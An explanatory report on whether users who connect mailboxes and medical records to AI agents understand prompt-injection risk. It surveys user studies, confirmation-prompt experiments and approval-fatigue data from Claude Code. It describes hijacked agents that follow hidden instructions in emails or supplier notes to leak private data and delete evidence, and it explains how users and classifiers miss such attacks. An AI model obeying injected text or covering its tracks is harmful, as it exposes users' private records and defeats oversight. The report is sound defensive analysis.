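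The People-First Chatbot Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in July, comes closer to addressing the problem. EPIC (2026), which helped write the model bill behind it, says the act would require chatbot companies to provide clear disclosures and material safeguards. Either bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

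CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials*, an October report by KFF Health News, describes a year-long campaign by federal health officials, technology executives and investors to persuade Americans to manage their medical records with apps and AI tools. Officials have also given the companies an unusual opportunity to press for loose regulation of AI health apps. The FTC, not the health department, enforces the breach rule for these apps, and the campaign could greatly increase the number of records the rule covers.

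## What users understand about the remaining risk

Companies rely on users' consent when they connect private accounts to an assistant. To weigh the risk, someone connecting a mailbox or medical records needs to know four things:

- the company collects their data
- the model makes mistakes
- a stranger's text can give the model orders
- safeguards leave some of that risk in place.

Many users worry about data collection and mistakes but are often vague about the details. Few notice when an attacker has hijacked the agent they are using, and researchers have hardly tested whether people know that safeguards can fail. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) states that nobody had yet systematically examined agents from the point of view of users' security and privacy.

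### What people share and connect

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 of them who used a chatbot at least once a week.

| What users reported | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
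| Gave it access to email | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Gave it content that someone else had created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Gave it both program access and other people's content | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Never removed sensitive details from what they entered | 18.8% | 25.8% |

An indirect injection requires both access to a program and other people's content. The survey probably undercounts this combination, because a connected mailbox brings in strangers' text even if the user never uploads any. It also predates the health and finance connectors that companies launched in 2026.

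More than 92 per cent of people who used chatbots at work said they never shared bank details, passwords or passport numbers with them. Connectors make this caution less useful, since a single approval can give an agent access to a mailbox that contains all three.

Grosse and Ebert tested only what users knew about data collection. They found that 53.8 per cent did not know that companies could train models on what users entered, and 76.5 per cent were unsure whether they could opt out. The only significant predictor of whether people connected programs at work was whether their employer allowed chatbots; concern about security did not predict it.

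*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a poll on connecting accounts, an online study of 203 US adults. Participants trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. They chose "always share" for 48.9 per cent of health and fitness requests but 22.2 per cent of financial ones. Including one-time approvals, they agreed to about 88 per cent of requests from a hospital booking tool and 75 per cent from a banking tool. Even people who named health as a privacy concern chose "always share" for 44.6 per cent of health requests.

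People were therefore more willing to share health data, although a bank can refund stolen money and nobody can undo the leak of a diagnosis. The health category included fairly harmless data, such as fitness tracking, so the comparison doesn't show that people would share a full medical record more readily than a bank statement.

In a quarter of the decisions, Wu and colleagues had the assistant ask for data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. A hijacked agent could exploit this by making a request for the user's diagnosis look like part of the task. All participants saw a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much data, so the study cannot show whether the warning made them more careful.

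In a Dutch experiment, *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 adults to imagine discussing a condition with a chatbot or sending it a photo of a doctor's letter. Those who saw more risks were less willing to disclose medical data, and those who saw more benefits were more willing. One of the ten risks it asked about was that the chatbot could leak private information. But the study averaged the ten into one score, and people who fear leaks may be thinking of a careless company or an ordinary hacker rather than prompt injection. The result is also a correlation, so it does not show that explaining prompt injection would make anyone share less.

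### What people think the danger is

Interviews show more clearly what people mean when they call an agent risky. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents that operate a browser or screen. Many had no clear idea what the agents collected or who received it. The participants worried mainly that a company would keep or reuse screenshots, or sell the information in them. Some also mentioned mistakes by the model.

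One participant came close to describing an injection attack, imagining a malicious actor who takes control of the browser, opens the user's email and sends out the contents. In the quoted remark, the participant didn't explain how the attacker would gain control, so we can't tell whether they knew that a sentence on a web page could be enough. All 15 participants had degrees and some had built their own agents, so most patients probably know less.

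Zhang and colleagues then built a browser add-on that hides private details from an agent and pauses the agent before it uses very sensitive ones. In a test with 14 people, participants perceived less risk with the add-on and didn't find the work harder. The add-on reduced what the agent could see, but it detected private information with an average accuracy of only 75.4 per cent, so people who feel safer may overlook what it misses.

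American women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about false answers on reproductive health and about who would receive their data. They checked answers against other sources and held back personal details. Checking also gives some protection against answers an attacker has altered, but holding back details does little to protect someone who has already connected their whole health record.

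Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Even these professionals understood agents mostly through what they could see, such as finished work and logs, and were less sure what happened to data behind the scenes. First-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also formed their ideas of how an agent works from its results. People who rely on results can miss a hidden attack. A victim of ShadowLeak would have received an ordinary-looking report and had every reason to think the agent was working well.

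The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. These users thought of risk in terms of which files, passwords and networks the agent could reach, and they settled this at installation. If patients behave similarly, they will be most receptive to a warning when they connect their records. They may not reconsider the decision when they add an email account months later, although the account gives strangers a way to reach the agent.

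### Who notices a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people, most of whom used AI often. Participants didn't know the study was about security, and each completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a malicious email made the agent send private information in a reply and then delete the evidence. In another, a tampered questionnaire distorted a medical report. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

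Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed a problem, counting those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7 per cent could describe the attack. Participants rated the medical task the most serious of the nine, yet only 7.3 per cent noticed anything wrong with it. Participants who felt sure they could spot problems with AI did so 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the rest.

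Of the results in these studies, the 2.7 per cent figure comes closest to measuring whether people understand that a model can follow instructions in a stranger's text. It could understate their knowledge, because someone who has heard of prompt injection may miss an example while busy with a task. Some of the nine attacks also corrupted the agent's memory or tools, which is harder to describe than a hidden instruction.

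Li and colleagues compared the opening notice with two stronger warnings. The share of participants who noticed a problem rose to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall.

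The alert worked best when participants could easily check the result. In the cover letter task, it raised the share who noticed from 6.3 to 40 per cent, but in the email task only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. The alert also depended on software that had already identified suspicious output, and a company with such software could block the action instead of asking the user.

Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that someone was protecting them. A security notice on a company's health page could reassure patients in the same way unless it says plainly that attacks sometimes succeed.

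It is still unknown whether a warning changes what people connect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied ChatGPT and Claude users who received warnings about risks as they chatted. It measured how they experienced the warnings and did not establish any lasting change in behaviour. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to see different screens when they were about to connect a real account.

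### What a confirmation prompt can catch

Confirmation prompts are less demanding for users, who only have to recognise a bad request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

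Each volunteer used one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
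| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Ordinary users would probably do worse, because half the requests in this experiment were unsafe and real attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, someone who reviewed all 1,000 as carefully as the volunteers with the best prompt would refuse about 142 legitimate requests and, on average, catch less than one attack. At the 33 seconds per request that the volunteers typically took, the review would last more than nine hours. Users who stop checking are responding sensibly to how rarely checking catches an attack, even though an attack can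 then get through.

Products also vary in how much they show users when asking for permission. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some have asked users to allow an action without giving any context. Even the weakest prompt in the experiment gave users more information.

### Approval fatigue

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

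A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them. An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of how carefully users review requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

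This decline is a sign of habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite older research that found the same problem with other kinds of consent. Few people read or understood the permission screens that phone apps showed at installation, and people accepted dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. The effect of browser warnings depended heavily on their design.

But habituation explains only part of the result, since five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and the code was not their own. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

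Anthropic used the experiment to support replacing most approval prompts with auto mode, whose classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. Anthropic designed the comparison and was promoting the product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is too wide for that to explain all of it. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many people who never write code will also see fewer prompts.

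Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain a command's effects to 31.

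These findings add to the doubts about OpenAI's decision that ChatGPT would no longer ask by default before using health data. OpenAI based that decision on how many users had turned the prompts off, but Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

A more favourable reading is that experienced users have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent with experience. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This works for a programmer who can see the agent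 going wrong, but a patient cannot interrupt a leak that happens on a company's servers.

### How far coding users can stand for patients

A programmer may see hundreds of prompts a day, while a patient asking about a test result might see one or two a week. Patients should tire of prompts more slowly, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is weak evidence about them. They also have a stronger reason to pay attention, because the records are their own.

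A request to email a test result is also easier to judge than a line of code. When Claude Code shows users a plan in ordinary language, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual commands. The gap may partly reflect people changing their minds about the work, but it suggests that they read a request more closely when they can understand it.

Programmers know more about how software fails, and patients may find it harder to tell whether an unfamiliar address belongs to their clinic. But expertise doesn't reliably protect users. In Li and colleagues' coding tasks, technical professionals noticed attacks less often than other participants.

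The exact approval rates from Claude Code therefore cannot be applied to patients. The broader finding that people miss many attacks probably can, because Hossain and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found this in tasks involving email and documents. None of these experiments tested patients with their own medical records.

### Which kinds of knowledge researchers have measured

The table shows how the main studies bear on the four things a user needs to know.

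| Study | Data is collected | The model errs | A stranger's text can command it | Safeguards leave some risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Tested knowledge of training and opt-outs | Not measured | Measured exposure, not knowledge | Not measured |
| Beets and colleagues | Measured worry about leaks as part of a combined score | Not measured separately | Not measured | Not measured |
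| Wu and colleagues | Measured choices about sharing | Warned participants but did not test them | Told participants that tools might be malicious | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Asked in interviews | Some participants raised it | One participant came close | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Not measured | Asked how far people trusted AI to be accurate | Asked people to describe the attack | Measured only changes in trust |
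| Hossain and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Tested whether people refused the resulting action | Not measured |
| Anthropic | Not measured | Tested whether people refused dangerous commands | Not measured | Not measured |

The last column is nearly empty, although it concerns the risk that companies ask users to accept. An inexpensive survey could fill much of it by asking people with connected accounts whether their assistant could ever follow instructions in a stranger's email, and whether the company can always prevent this.

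### Whether consent can be informed

To give informed consent to an operation, a patient needs to know the serious risks and the alternatives, but not how the anaesthetic works. The short warning suggested earlier would meet that standard for someone connecting medical records.

Users who know only that the company stores data and that the model makes mistakes have consented to those risks, but not to the risk of prompt injection. They might check the privacy settings and ask a doctor about any surprising answer, but neither precaution would stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to send their health record to a stranger. Evidence suggests that many users are in this position, though no survey has established how many.

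The opposing view is that people sensibly leave such risks to companies, as bank customers leave fraud detection to their bank. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' interviews who relied on a company's reputation were using a reasonable shortcut. The experiments support this view, because people were bad at spotting attacks even with warnings or detailed evidence, while Anthropic's classifier was far better than the company's testers at catching dangerous commands. Asking patients to spot attacks would give them a responsibility they cannot meet.

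Relying on a company is reasonable only if it faces penalties for carelessness. Airlines answer to regulators who can ground their aircraft, and they can't hide a crash. A company's reputation for protecting email is weaker evidence that it is careful, because victims of a leak may never learn of it.

The two views also concern different decisions. A company is better placed to judge whether a request is an attack, and it should not leave that to a tired user. But it cannot know how much a leak would harm a given person. A disclosed diagnosis would embarrass one patient but could end another's career, so only the patient can decide whether convenient answers are worth that risk.

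Many people would probably connect their records even if they knew the risk, and for someone managing a complicated illness that may well be the right choice. But if nobody told them that a stranger's email could expose those records, the company cannot treat their click as evidence that they accepted the risk.
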